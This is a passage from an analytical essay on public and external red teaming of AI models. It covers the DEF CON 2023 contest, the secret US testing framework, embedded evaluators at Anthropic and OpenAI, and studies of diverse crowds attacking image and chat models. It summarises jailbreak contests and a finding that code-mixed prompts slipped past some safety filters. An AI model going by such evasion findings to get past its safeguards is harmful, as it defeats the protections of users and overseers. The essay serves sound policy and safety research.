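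The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the Trump administration's AI testing framework. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records total 60 pages and include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government withheld them despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

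Submitting a model to this review could delay a developer by weeks, so taking part might be better evidence of its intentions than lending a model to DEF CON was. But the public can't easily judge that evidence because the framework is secret, leaving them no reliable way of knowing what officials test for or what a company must do if its model does badly. Some developers may also not feel free to refuse, and a company that joins out of fear reveals little about its commitment to safety. The Center for AI Safety notes that the government had already tried to restrict access to advanced models on national security grounds, in one case through export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that the review could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

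International promises have been vaguer. The French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November 2026. The version published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The companies include Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face and OpenAI, four of the eight developers whose models contestants attacked at DEF CON.

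The developers agreed to support testing by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets evaluators work inside its offices could therefore argue that it need do nothing new, and so could a company that finds outside testing inappropriate. The French group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

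The Paris Call promises the public access to some evaluation findings but does not invite the public to test anything. Its signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared repository open to everyone, which could include red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. If they do this, outsiders could compare developers, which the anonymous DEF CON data never allowed. But the signatories will presumably decide for themselves what counts as sensitive.

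### Substitute or stepping stone?

The voluntary public tests held in the United States in 2023 may have taken the place of binding rules by making it look as though someone was already dealing with the problem. Or they may instead have helped prepare such rules by giving officials and companies practice and getting them used to outside testing.

A public test could plausibly replace a rule. CSET (2025) observes that when a company says "we will red-team this AI model for safety", people often hear a promise that the model will be safe, although the test can only look for problems. A legislator who hears it that way may see less need for a law. But showing that this happened would require finding someone who held back from regulating because of the tests, and the official statements of 2023 point the other way. The July document called the companies' promises "only a first step in developing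 and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them only until regulations on the same issues took effect.

Such statements are easy to make, but the government acted on these by imposing the reporting duty less than three months after DEF CON. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law while Biden was in office, as the substitute theory would predict. But a divided Congress would probably not have passed one even without public tests.

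The argument that public red teaming was a stepping stone to regulation rests partly on officials' stated aims. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, told Diamond that external red teaming "will help pave the way for government oversight and regulation". The order of events seems to support this. The announcement came in May, the commitments in July, the contest in August and a binding order in October.

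The companies signed the commitments before the contest, so its results cannot have influenced them. White House officials were already preparing executive actions in July. The organisers published only headline figures before Biden signed the order, and their full report came out five months afterwards. If the contest helped to produce the order, it must have done so in some other way, perhaps through publicity or what OSTP staff learned while helping design the challenges.

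The DEF CON contest and Executive Order 14110 could also have had the same cause. ChatGPT's success alarmed many people and put pressure on the administration to respond, and it might well have issued the same order even if the organisers had cancelled the contest for good, as they nearly did. The European Union made adversarial testing a legal duty without first staging a public contest on that scale, which suggests that binding rules do not require such events. Public contests might still make rules easier to pass in a country where companies have more power to resist regulation. One case cannot settle whether the contest influenced the order, but early drafts of the order, or testimony from the people who wrote it, would be much better evidence than the timing.

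Whatever the contest contributed, a new president undid the result in a day, and testing later resumed after models had become much more capable. In between, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, concluded that voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the US government would probably be insufficient as transparency became more burdensome for the companies. This fits the signalling argument, since a company can easily keep a voluntary promise while the burden is small.

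The European Union made red teaming a legal duty, and the United States did so in part for a time, but neither required the public to be involved. The strongest official support for public involvement is still the voluntary NIST profile of 2024.

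## How independent is a test that needs the tested company's consent?

The White House described the DEF CON contest as independent, but the organisers could not have held it without the companies' agreement. A company whose consent is needed can refuse to take part or set conditions for the use of its model. Even if it sets none, organisers who fear a refusal have a reason to demand less.

A test can be independent even if it needs the company's consent. Large companies pay the accountants who audit them, and investors still rely on the audit, partly because the law requires it and restricts who may carry it out. A developer could agree to a red-teaming event and then leave every important decision to the testers. So it helps to ask who controls each part of a test before calling the whole test independent.

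IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, a think tank's advice to the US standards agency, recommends that outsiders who examine a model have enough access, independence, expertise and resources. Evaluators also have a standard called AEF-1. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as covering the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and its staff contributed to the standard. For a red-teaming event, independence comes down to eight things that an outsider can check:

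1. Access: what the testers can see and use, and whether the company can take it away.
2. Model and version: who picks the system, and whether customers use the same one.
3. Scope: who decides which failures count.
4. Platform: who runs the machines and software for the test.
5. Funding: who pays, in money or in kind.
6. Grading: who decides whether a reported failure is real.
7. Data: who keeps the records and who else may see them.
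8. Publication: who decides what comes out, when, and with which names attached.

### The DEF CON contest, part by part

Contestants could only type into a chat window and read the replies, using access keys that the companies had issued. The companies also chose which version of their models to supply. Some sent research models with little safety training, so not all of them picked the version that would look best. But readers of the results can't tell which failures came from products in use at the time.

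The companies had less control over the scope. Their staff attended the design meetings, but Humane Intelligence led the design, and the challenges followed a White House document. The organisers and their judges also seem to have largely controlled the grading.

The platform's independence is harder to defend, because Scale AI ran it and most of the developers were Scale's customers, according to AI Village. Scale was recording the failures of companies it depended on for business. AI Village's account mentions failed logins and a slow website but no tampering. For the following year, AI Village planned to host the contest software itself, with only a small remote part to call the companies' models, and to publish the code for others to inspect. The main reason was DEF CON's unreliable network, but the change would also have meant that the companies' supplier no longer ran the platform.

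Companies being tested provided some of the funding in kind. Google lent and configured the laptops, and NVIDIA gave the winners graphics processors as prizes. The contest report also thanks the White House science office for its sponsorship. The companies' contributions were small for their size, but organisers who hope to borrow 200 laptops again have some reason to stay on good terms with Google.

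The companies' control was greatest over the data and publication, where they had obtained anonymity and a six-month delay. Employees of Google and Cohere were also among the report's five authors. In their summary, which OODA Loop reproduces, the authors acknowledged that some of them represented companies, but stated that their analysis "was conducted in an independent manner". They presented the mixture as a strength because it combined the developers' inside knowledge with the outside view of government and civil society.

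That statement covers the step from the dataset to the findings, and it is fairly believable for that step. The conversations carried no company names, so an author from Google could not easily have treated Google's model leniently. But all eight companies shared an interest in language models in general looking manageable, and removing the names doesn't address that.

The statement can cover only the analysis. By then, the companies had already chosen their models and negotiated their anonymity. The summary also doesn't explain whether the partners who reviewed the report in advance could insist on changes. A list of the changes reviewers requested, showing which were accepted, would have let readers judge for themselves.

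### Testing without an invitation

The simplest way to avoid a company's terms is to test without asking for its cooperation. Anyone with an ordinary account can attack a chatbot, as thousands of people did when ChatGPT came out. An uninvited tester picks the model, decides what counts as a failure, keeps the conversations and can name the company.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers' terms of service, and the way developers enforce them, discourage safety research as well as misuse. A researcher who repeatedly asks a model for forbidden content looks much like someone who wants that content, so the developer may close the researcher's account. Some researchers also fear legal action for testing models or publishing their findings.

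Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour for people who research safety in good faith and follow the developer's rules for disclosing flaws. The developer would promise not to sue them for their research (the legal part) or suspend their accounts for it (the technical part). Researchers need both promises, because with only one they could still be sued or lose access in the middle of a study. The main difficulty is telling researchers from people who merely claim to be researchers. If the developer alone decides who qualifies, testing still depends on its consent.

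OpenAI permits some outside testing. It writes in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a disclosure under an international reporting scheme, that responsible red teaming by good-faith security researchers is "permitted and encouraged" through its bug bounty. It has also created a separate bounty for safety flaws, which SecurityBrief UK reports is open to researchers who apply. According to Generation Digital's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, the safety programme excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), especially when they lead to no demonstrable harm.

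That exclusion removes much of what people do at a public red-teaming event. It makes some sense for a bounty, since a company won't want to pay for every rude output, but a safe harbour has to protect people whose findings the company never wanted. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues describe would cover good-faith work whether or not the developer had invited it.

Even with full protection, an uninvited tester sees only what a customer sees. The developer can also change a hosted model between the test and publication, then reply that the finding is out of date. Models that anyone can download are an exception, because a tester can run a fixed copy and nobody can suspend access to it.

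### Networks the developer chooses

Some companies choose the outsiders they work with. In July 2026 Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes its two parts. The company gave unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, and it is building a network of specialists who will join its red teaming where its own staff lack expertise, for example in particular languages, regions or types of attack.

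The gifts leave the laboratories considerable freedom. Microsoft writes that it does not want to steer the research towards its product requirements, and it asks for no set deliverables. The gifts are also small. A University of Washington laboratory received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026), and NYU (2026) reports the same sum for a research group there. If all 18 gifts were that size, the programme would have cost Microsoft $450,000. A university is unlikely to depend on $25,000, although a laboratory hoping for a second gift might hesitate to embarrass Microsoft.

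The specialist network is closer to contracted help. Microsoft fairly calls the alliance "a formalized global extension" of its own red team, since the company decides whom to invite and where it needs them. In its announcement, Microsoft does not explain who will own the specialists' findings or whether they may publish them. The specialists may well find problems that Microsoft's staff would miss, such as abuse in a language nobody on the team speaks, but the public would learn of these only if somebody had the right to publish them.

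Longpre and colleagues had already argued that the special access programmes some developers offer researchers represent too few communities, have too little money and are not independent of the company's incentives. Microsoft has partly answered the complaint about representation by recruiting on six continents, but it still chooses who takes part.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October and November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for outside evaluators to work on their premises. Apollo Research argues for this approach in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and some of the worst accidents could happen during that time. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures,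 such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testers can't learn about those by chatting with the model. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it is partly arguing for its own role, but its argument applies to every public contest held so far.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give embedded evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun doing this with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the reasoning. The company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and tell the public what they conclude.

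Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools and has no veto over what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR published its first assessment under these arrangements on 5 November, concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from mid-August, held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted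 free use of Anthropic's models.

The public can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. They were free to reveal the redactions and to share their highest-level conclusions about risk, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

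When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to hand over the full report. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

METR published a judgement that differed from Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would probably have left that out.

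OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar promise in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, set out its terms in detail in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw written reasoning.
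- OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.
- OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may reveal whether these affected its conclusions.
- Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models.

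Transluce can't write publicly about the models that outsiders can't otherwise reach, which removes much of the public benefit of its deeper access. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). An unusual rule in the terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may disclose any refusal to confirm, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

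NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' view that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Von Arx considers those conversations important because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

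Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is the least like an outside check. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's assessments, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. But Goodfire had reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It replies in general terms on its website that it is funded by donations and discloses any conflict of interest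 it can't remove.

METR's November review weakens the charge that friendship would keep METR quiet. The stronger objection is that Anthropic can end METR's work there whenever it wants, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors after a bad report. Even an evaluator with honest staff has to consider that risk if it wants to return the next year.

### What deeper access costs

| Part of the test | DEF CON 2023 | Uninvited testing | Microsoft's alliance | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
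|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Chat window, with keys from the companies | Same as any customer; the developer can suspend it | For people Microsoft selects; depth not stated | Employee-like; Anthropic can end it | A handful of models and selected records |
| Model and version | Companies chose | Tester chooses among released models | Not stated | Company-wide data, not one model | Agreed with OpenAI; includes an internal model |
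| Scope | Organisers led, companies took part | Tester decides | Laboratories choose; specialists fill Microsoft's gaps | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
| Platform | A supplier to most of the companies | Tester's own, or the developer's servers | Not stated | Anthropic's offices and equipment | OpenAI's offices and equipment |
| Funding | Partly in kind from tested companies | Tester finds it | Gifts to laboratories; specialists' pay not stated | No payment; free model use | No payment; free computing |
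| Grading | Organisers' judges | Tester | Not stated | METR | Transluce |
| Data | Released in part, without company names | Tester keeps it | Not stated | Much of the key evidence stays secret | Full findings go to a board committee |
| Publication | After six months, with advance review | Tester decides, at some legal risk | Specialists' rights not stated | No veto, but Anthropic can redact | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal models |

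Companies usually attach more conditions to deeper access, for good reason. An evaluator who reads training records learns things that a competitor or a criminal could use, so someone has to check what the evaluator releases. But the company does the checking, and it also has an interest in hiding what is merely embarrassing. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction protects sensitive information or the company's reputation. METR's right to describe what it had to leave out is the best remedy so far, though readers still have to trust METR's description.

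Companies that give testers more access don't always demand more control in return. At DEF CON the companies gave contestants only a chat window and still obtained anonymity and a delay in publication. Anthropic gave METR far more access and kept no veto over publication. OpenAI offered Transluce less access than METR had, on the condition that it publish nothing about internal models. Companies can therefore give outsiders both deeper access and a stronger right to publish than most have so far, and confidentiality doesn't fully explain why their terms differ.

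The arrangements also differ in what the public learns. After DEF CON, people could read the conversations but could not tell which company's model was used in each. After METR's assessment, they knew the company and the conclusion but could see little of the evidence behind it. An uninvited tester can publish the company's name, the evidence and the conclusion, but only about the product on sale.

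Missing evidence matters more when the science is less settled. Readers can accept a laboratory's verdict on drinking water without seeing the raw measurements, because any competent laboratory would measure lead in much the same way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that research on losing control of AI is far from having settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore thinks it premature to talk of "auditing" and wants the evidence itself made public. METR's report supports this point by acknowledging that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might have interpreted it differently, but outsiders cannot examine it to find out.

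Opening a test to the public does not solve this problem. If twice as many people had attended the DEF CON contest, the companies would still have picked the models and kept their names out of the results. METR's small team worked without public participation, yet it could name the company and publish its disagreement. The advantage of a crowd is that a company would struggle to keep thousands of witnesses quiet, but the DEF CON organisers gave up most of that advantage when they agreed that contestants would not know whose model they had broken.

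## Who takes part, and does a wider crowd find different harms?

Supporters of public red teaming usually argue for inviting a large, mixed crowd because people from varied backgrounds find failures that specialists miss, and because the people a technology affects should have a say in it. Researchers can test the first claim by comparing what different groups find, but that comparison wouldn't show whether people have a say, which depends on who can change the test or the model. A crowd could find hundreds of new harms without gaining the power to change either.

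In a clean test of whether a wider crowd finds different harms, a mixed crowd and a team of specialists would get the same model, instructions and time, and independent judges would compare the results. None of the studies below had specialists attack the models alongside the public. They compare the public with professional raters, members of a targeted group with outsiders, or students in Africa and India with an online crowd.

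### Who recognises a harm

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes an online competition that ran from July to October 2023. Participants looked for harmless-sounding prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. For example, a request for a sleeping horse in ketchup could produce what looked like a dead horse in blood. Of the 214 people who tried the site, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 images. Fourteen professional safety raters checked the submissions, with five rating each one.

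The professional raters largely agreed with the participants about sexual images, but not about stereotypes. Participants put 821 submissions in the sexual images category, and at least three of the five raters did so for 769. Participants reported stereotypes or bias in 407 submissions, but three or more raters saw them in only 3, and at least one rater saw them in 150.

Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds shape what they see as a stereotype. If so, the crowd noticed harms that the professionals missed. But some participants may have applied the label too freely, since rejected submissions carried no penalty. The leaderboard awarded points only when raters judged an image unsafe, so it probably gave the least credit for the kind of failure a wider crowd is supposed to find.

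This crowd was also fairly narrow, even though the website was open. One enthusiast supplied about 37% of the submissions. Judging by visits to the site, more than half the participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, showed 1,000 images from the competition to a much more varied set of judges, 637 people spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The average differences between groups were small. A woman had a 55% chance of giving an image a higher harm score than a man did, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 57% for Black raters compared with White raters, and 50.3% for the youngest age group compared with the oldest. Agreement among all the raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

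Small average differences can still change the verdict on particular images. The researchers simulated panels of five raters, a realistic size for a safety check. In the bias category, all-South Asian, all-Latino and all-Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 images that panels drawn from everyone else passed, or about one in eighteen of the category's 450 images.

The study also compared its raters with the competition's professionals, who missed many of the bias cases that the mixed group flagged. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to a direct comparison between a crowd and specialists, and it favours the crowd on bias. But the researchers had chosen images that divided earlier judges, which probably widened the gap. They also treated the mixed group's verdict as correct, so any disagreement counted as the professionals' mistake. Nobody had recorded the professionals' own backgrounds,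 so the study can't separate the effect of those backgrounds from the effect of their training.

Google DeepMind's *STAR* study treated provoking a harm and judging one as separate tasks. In January 2024, 225 paid testers held 8,360 conversations with a company's model. Their instructions specified which rule to make the model break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the hate speech and stereotype attacks, and non-members carried out the rest.

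Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives the outsiders' figure as 30%, which doesn't fit its own breakdown by rule.) Most of the difference came from hate speech, where the rates were 50% and 41%. The rates for stereotypes were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be chance. Members were no better than outsiders at attacking the model. They got it to break the intended rule in 26% of attempts, compared with 29% for outsiders, which could also be chance.

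In this study, background affected which harms people recognised more than which harms they could provoke. This fits with AI Village's trial at Howard University, where Sven Cattell lacked the cultural background to grade some entries. If the *STAR* result holds more widely, organisers who want to benefit from a mixed crowd should recruit graders as broadly as contestants.

### What local knowledge adds

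An attacker's background may matter more when the task requires knowledge that outsiders lack. Everyone in the *STAR* study lived in the United States and wrote in English. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. At least 524 people submitted 26,139 images over about twelve weeks, using a site modelled on the Nibbler competition.

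Some of the problems they found would be hard to spot from California. A prompt for an Ewe surgeon (the Ewe are a West African people) produced an image of a white man operating on a sheep. Participants in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye because of the local association between cats and witchcraft. A participant in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect and expected to see a child touching an elder's feet, but the image showed a handshake.

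Few developers would call a handshake a safety failure, and some might not count the cat's eye as one either. A wider crowd brings broader definitions of harm as well as new examples, so someone has to decide which definitions count. The submission form already reflected one set of definitions, since participants had to pick a type of harm from a list or choose "Other" and explain. The researchers found many of the new harms in those explanations.

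Only 83 of the students' more than 20,000 different prompts also appeared in the online competition. This is weak evidence that the groups differ, because people rarely type the same sentence twice and two samples from a single crowd might overlap just as little. The range of subjects is better evidence. The online crowd made culturally specific references in 74% of its prompts, compared with 58% of the students', but it focused heavily on art. The students wrote more about food, ritual, law and social life.

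The students also mixed local languages with English, and the researchers checked whether this helped harmful requests get past automatic filters. A filter called ShieldGemma passed the mixed-language version but flagged the English translation for 2.13% of prompts, and did the reverse for 1.57%. For Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity, the figures were 5.27% and 4.97%. Mixing languages made both filters less consistent, but only slightly more lenient overall.

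Background explains only part of the difference between the students and the online crowd. The students also attended AI safety workshops and got feedback from supervisors, and the research team repeatedly told them to draw on their own surroundings and preferred language. Organisers who recruit a diverse crowd without preparing it this way may get much less from it.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people turn their experience into attacks. They recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as inferior. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area would hire only tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor and then disparages the candidate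 to a friend. Participants had 45 minutes each and together made 82 attempts, of which 52 counted as successful. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether graduates of elite universities would have found fewer failures using the same sample prompts.

### Who is missing, and what taking part costs

Most public tests still leave out large parts of the public. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out that most red-teaming datasets rely on English prompts, and that harms to LGBTQ+ people, young people and migrants may go unexamined if nobody writes prompts about them. Singapore's nine-country exercise went beyond English. Including children is harder, and the NIST pilot and the four-university study understandably admitted only adults, although children use chatbots too.

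Efforts to protect participants can also shut out the people a harm affects most. Kim and colleagues screened 117 applicants and excluded seven who showed signs of trauma. Excluding them was probably right, but it meant people the stereotype had hurt badly could not help test for it.

The 20 participants reported a large rise in distress and felt less confident that others valued their group. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. But participants' individual self-esteem held steady, and in interviews they described a stronger sense of agency from protecting others like themselves. Fourteen complained that the session was too short.

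Nobody at DEF CON asked for the on-call therapist, but about 39% of the students in Punjab used the counsellor that the four-university project paid for. The students worked with disturbing images for twelve weeks, while DEF CON participants worked with text for 50 minutes, so the difference doesn't prove that testing for harms to one's own community is more upsetting. But organisers who ask people to provoke insults about themselves shouldn't assume from DEF CON that nobody will want support.

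### A say in what?

Even a crowd that finds important new harms may have no influence over what happens next. In her 1969 article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on the subject, ranked public programmes on eight rungs by how much power they gave citizens. She called the lowest two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. The right-hand column below applies her rungs to AI testing.

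| Rung | What citizens get | A possible equivalent in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | They run the programme | Residents decide whether a model may be used in local services |
| 7. Delegated power | The deciding vote on some matters | A public panel can block a release |
| 6. Partnership | A share in decisions | A panel and the developer agree which flaws to fix first |
| 5. Placation | Seats on a body that others can overrule | Community members advise on the challenges |
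| 4. Consultation | A hearing, with no promise of action | Contestants submit the failures they find |
| 3. Informing | Information that flows one way | Visitors learn how models fail |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment of their attitudes instead of the problem | An event meant to calm fears about AI |
| 1. Manipulation | A role that exists for show | A company wants only the photographs |

Most public red-teaming events belong on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which she called consultation. Contestants can report failures in a finished system, but they have no vote on what gets built or fixed.

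Some organisations have had more say than individual contestants, at least in how the test was run. Civil society groups helped design the DEF CON challenges. In the four-university study, each university could adapt recruitment and payment to local conditions, and its own teachers supervised the work. But none of these arrangements gave participants a vote on whether to release a model.

Samantha, an AI governance expert and an organiser of a public red-teaming event, told Singh and colleagues that people do not need to be involved in the details of design because "they just want to be protected". That fairly describes how most people treat aircraft or medicines, but they can rely on regulators with the power to ground a plane or withdraw a drug. A red-teaming event has no such power. Her view also assumes that people agree on what they need protection from, which is doubtful given the disputes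 over stereotypes and local customs.

Affected people could have more influence if developers involved them earlier. Schwartz and colleagues recommend engaging outsiders throughout a project, partly to reveal possible harms before anyone builds the system. They point to a process from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, that begins by working out which groups the system is most likely to harm. Those groups could then argue against building the system, which is too late to do at a public red-teaming event because the system already exists.

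Two well-known critiques explain why the low rungs of participation can do damage. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned against participation-washing in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) and argued that participation is work and deserves recognition as such. Abeba Birhane and colleagues warned in *Power to the People?* (2022) that institutions can co-opt participation, and asked who ought to benefit most from it. On this reasoning, an event that openly offers only consultation is not participation-washing.

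### What participants get in return

Amari, one of the community college students whom Singh and colleagues interviewed after DEF CON, valued the chance to learn from experts and believed that models would become safer as more people tested them. But she worried that children elsewhere were already growing up with chatbots while many people in her own Black community had not heard of the event, and she wanted to "close that gap".

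Zuri saw some justice in opening the evaluation to more people, because it could shift power. She also feared that participants might give away personal information without understanding or agreeing to it. She said that from the outside companies seemed to be listening to communities, but "on the inside, they're just harvesting data". She thought the personal information was worth more to companies than the participants' feedback.

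Zuri was right that the companies gained data. Singh and colleagues list help with building red-teaming datasets among the benefits to developers. Whether the exchange was fair depends partly on what the contestants received. They were not paid, apart from prizes for the winners. If each of the 2,244 recorded participants used a full 50-minute session, they worked about 1,870 hours in total. The *STAR* study paid at least a living wage for 1,614 hours of red teaming.

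Payment elsewhere varied widely. The image-rating study paid $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average, and the Korean study paid $38 for a session of two hours or more. The four universities received funding that averaged $120 to $150 per person for work spread over twelve weeks. The Nibbler competition paid the professionals who checked the submissions but offered the submitters a place on a leaderboard and a chance to publish.

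Many contestants enjoy the work and would do it unpaid. But unpaid events favour people who have spare time and can afford to travel. Austin Carson had to raise money to bring community college students to Las Vegas. Asking people to work unpaid is also harder to defend when organisers want them for their experience of discrimination. *Organization Matters* (2025) calls the work of such contributors "invisible labor" and argues that institutions should support them.

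Organisers reply that public education is a purpose in itself. One told Singh and colleagues that people who make a chatbot say whatever they want come away thinking "maybe I shouldn't trust it". A contestant reported that many of her peers planned to start projects on generative AI when they returned to college. The critics' objections about power mostly don't apply to these benefits, because they don't depend on the developer fixing anything. But the evidence for these benefits comes from interviews, not measurements of what people learned. Education is also on the third rung of Arnstein's ladder. It usefully helps people cope with a flawed product but gives them no more control over it.

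The February 2024 event in Tulsa's Greenwood district put the most emphasis on education. SeedAI held it with Black Tech Street, a local community organisation, and called it "purple teaming", a security term for attackers and defenders working together. In one challenge, participants used a language model to plan a business launch, including its finances, marketing and product roadmap. This let them judge whether the technology was useful to them, which contests for provoking bad output don't test.

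Even so, the event moved too fast for some participants. One, under the pseudonym Whistledown, put the skill level in the room at "level zero to level one" and compared the experience to feeding caviar to a baby. Whistledown wanted organisers to start with the basics and build up slowly, because people can't influence a technology before they understand how it affects them. A contestant at DEF CON had 50 minutes to reach that understanding, while the students in Ghana, Nigeria and India had twelve weeks and regular feedback.

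## What can a crowd's results show about how safe a model is?

One conversation can prove that a model is capable of a particular failure, such as revealing a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. A contest that finds no failures proves much less, because the record would look the same whether the model was safe or the contestants had missed a trick that works.

Security specialists had recognised this problem by 1972, when a panel of experts studied how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share a computer. Groups of testers called tiger teams had been breaking into existing systems to show how weak they were. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) questioned the value of these tests, partly because the results depended so heavily on the testers' skill. Fixing every flaw a team found could still leave others. If a team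 found nothing, the system's security was still "unknown". The panel had no example of that, because every tiger team it knew of had succeeded.

Crowds that attack language models usually succeed, so the useful information is how often a model fails and under what conditions. That is much harder to learn from a contest than whether it can fail at all.

### Which attempts count

Organisers often summarise a contest with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. The rate depends on what they count as an attempt. In a hypothetical contest, players hold 10,000 conversations with a chatbot and submit the 1,000 in which they think they succeeded. Graders accept 760. The success rate is 76% if each submission counts as an attempt and 7.6% if each conversation does. Both figures are correct, so a critic could cite the higher one and the company the lower.

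As with the success rates from the 2023 DEF CON contest, neither figure is the chatbot's error rate in normal use. The players may have overlooked failures in the 9,000 ungraded conversations, but they were also trying to cause failures, so they probably saw more of them than ordinary customers would.

Counting every attempt gives a success rate, but a rate pooled across models doesn't show how safe any one of them is. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs prize competitions for attacking AI, counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, an average of 3.4% across 22 models and 44 kinds of harmful behaviour.

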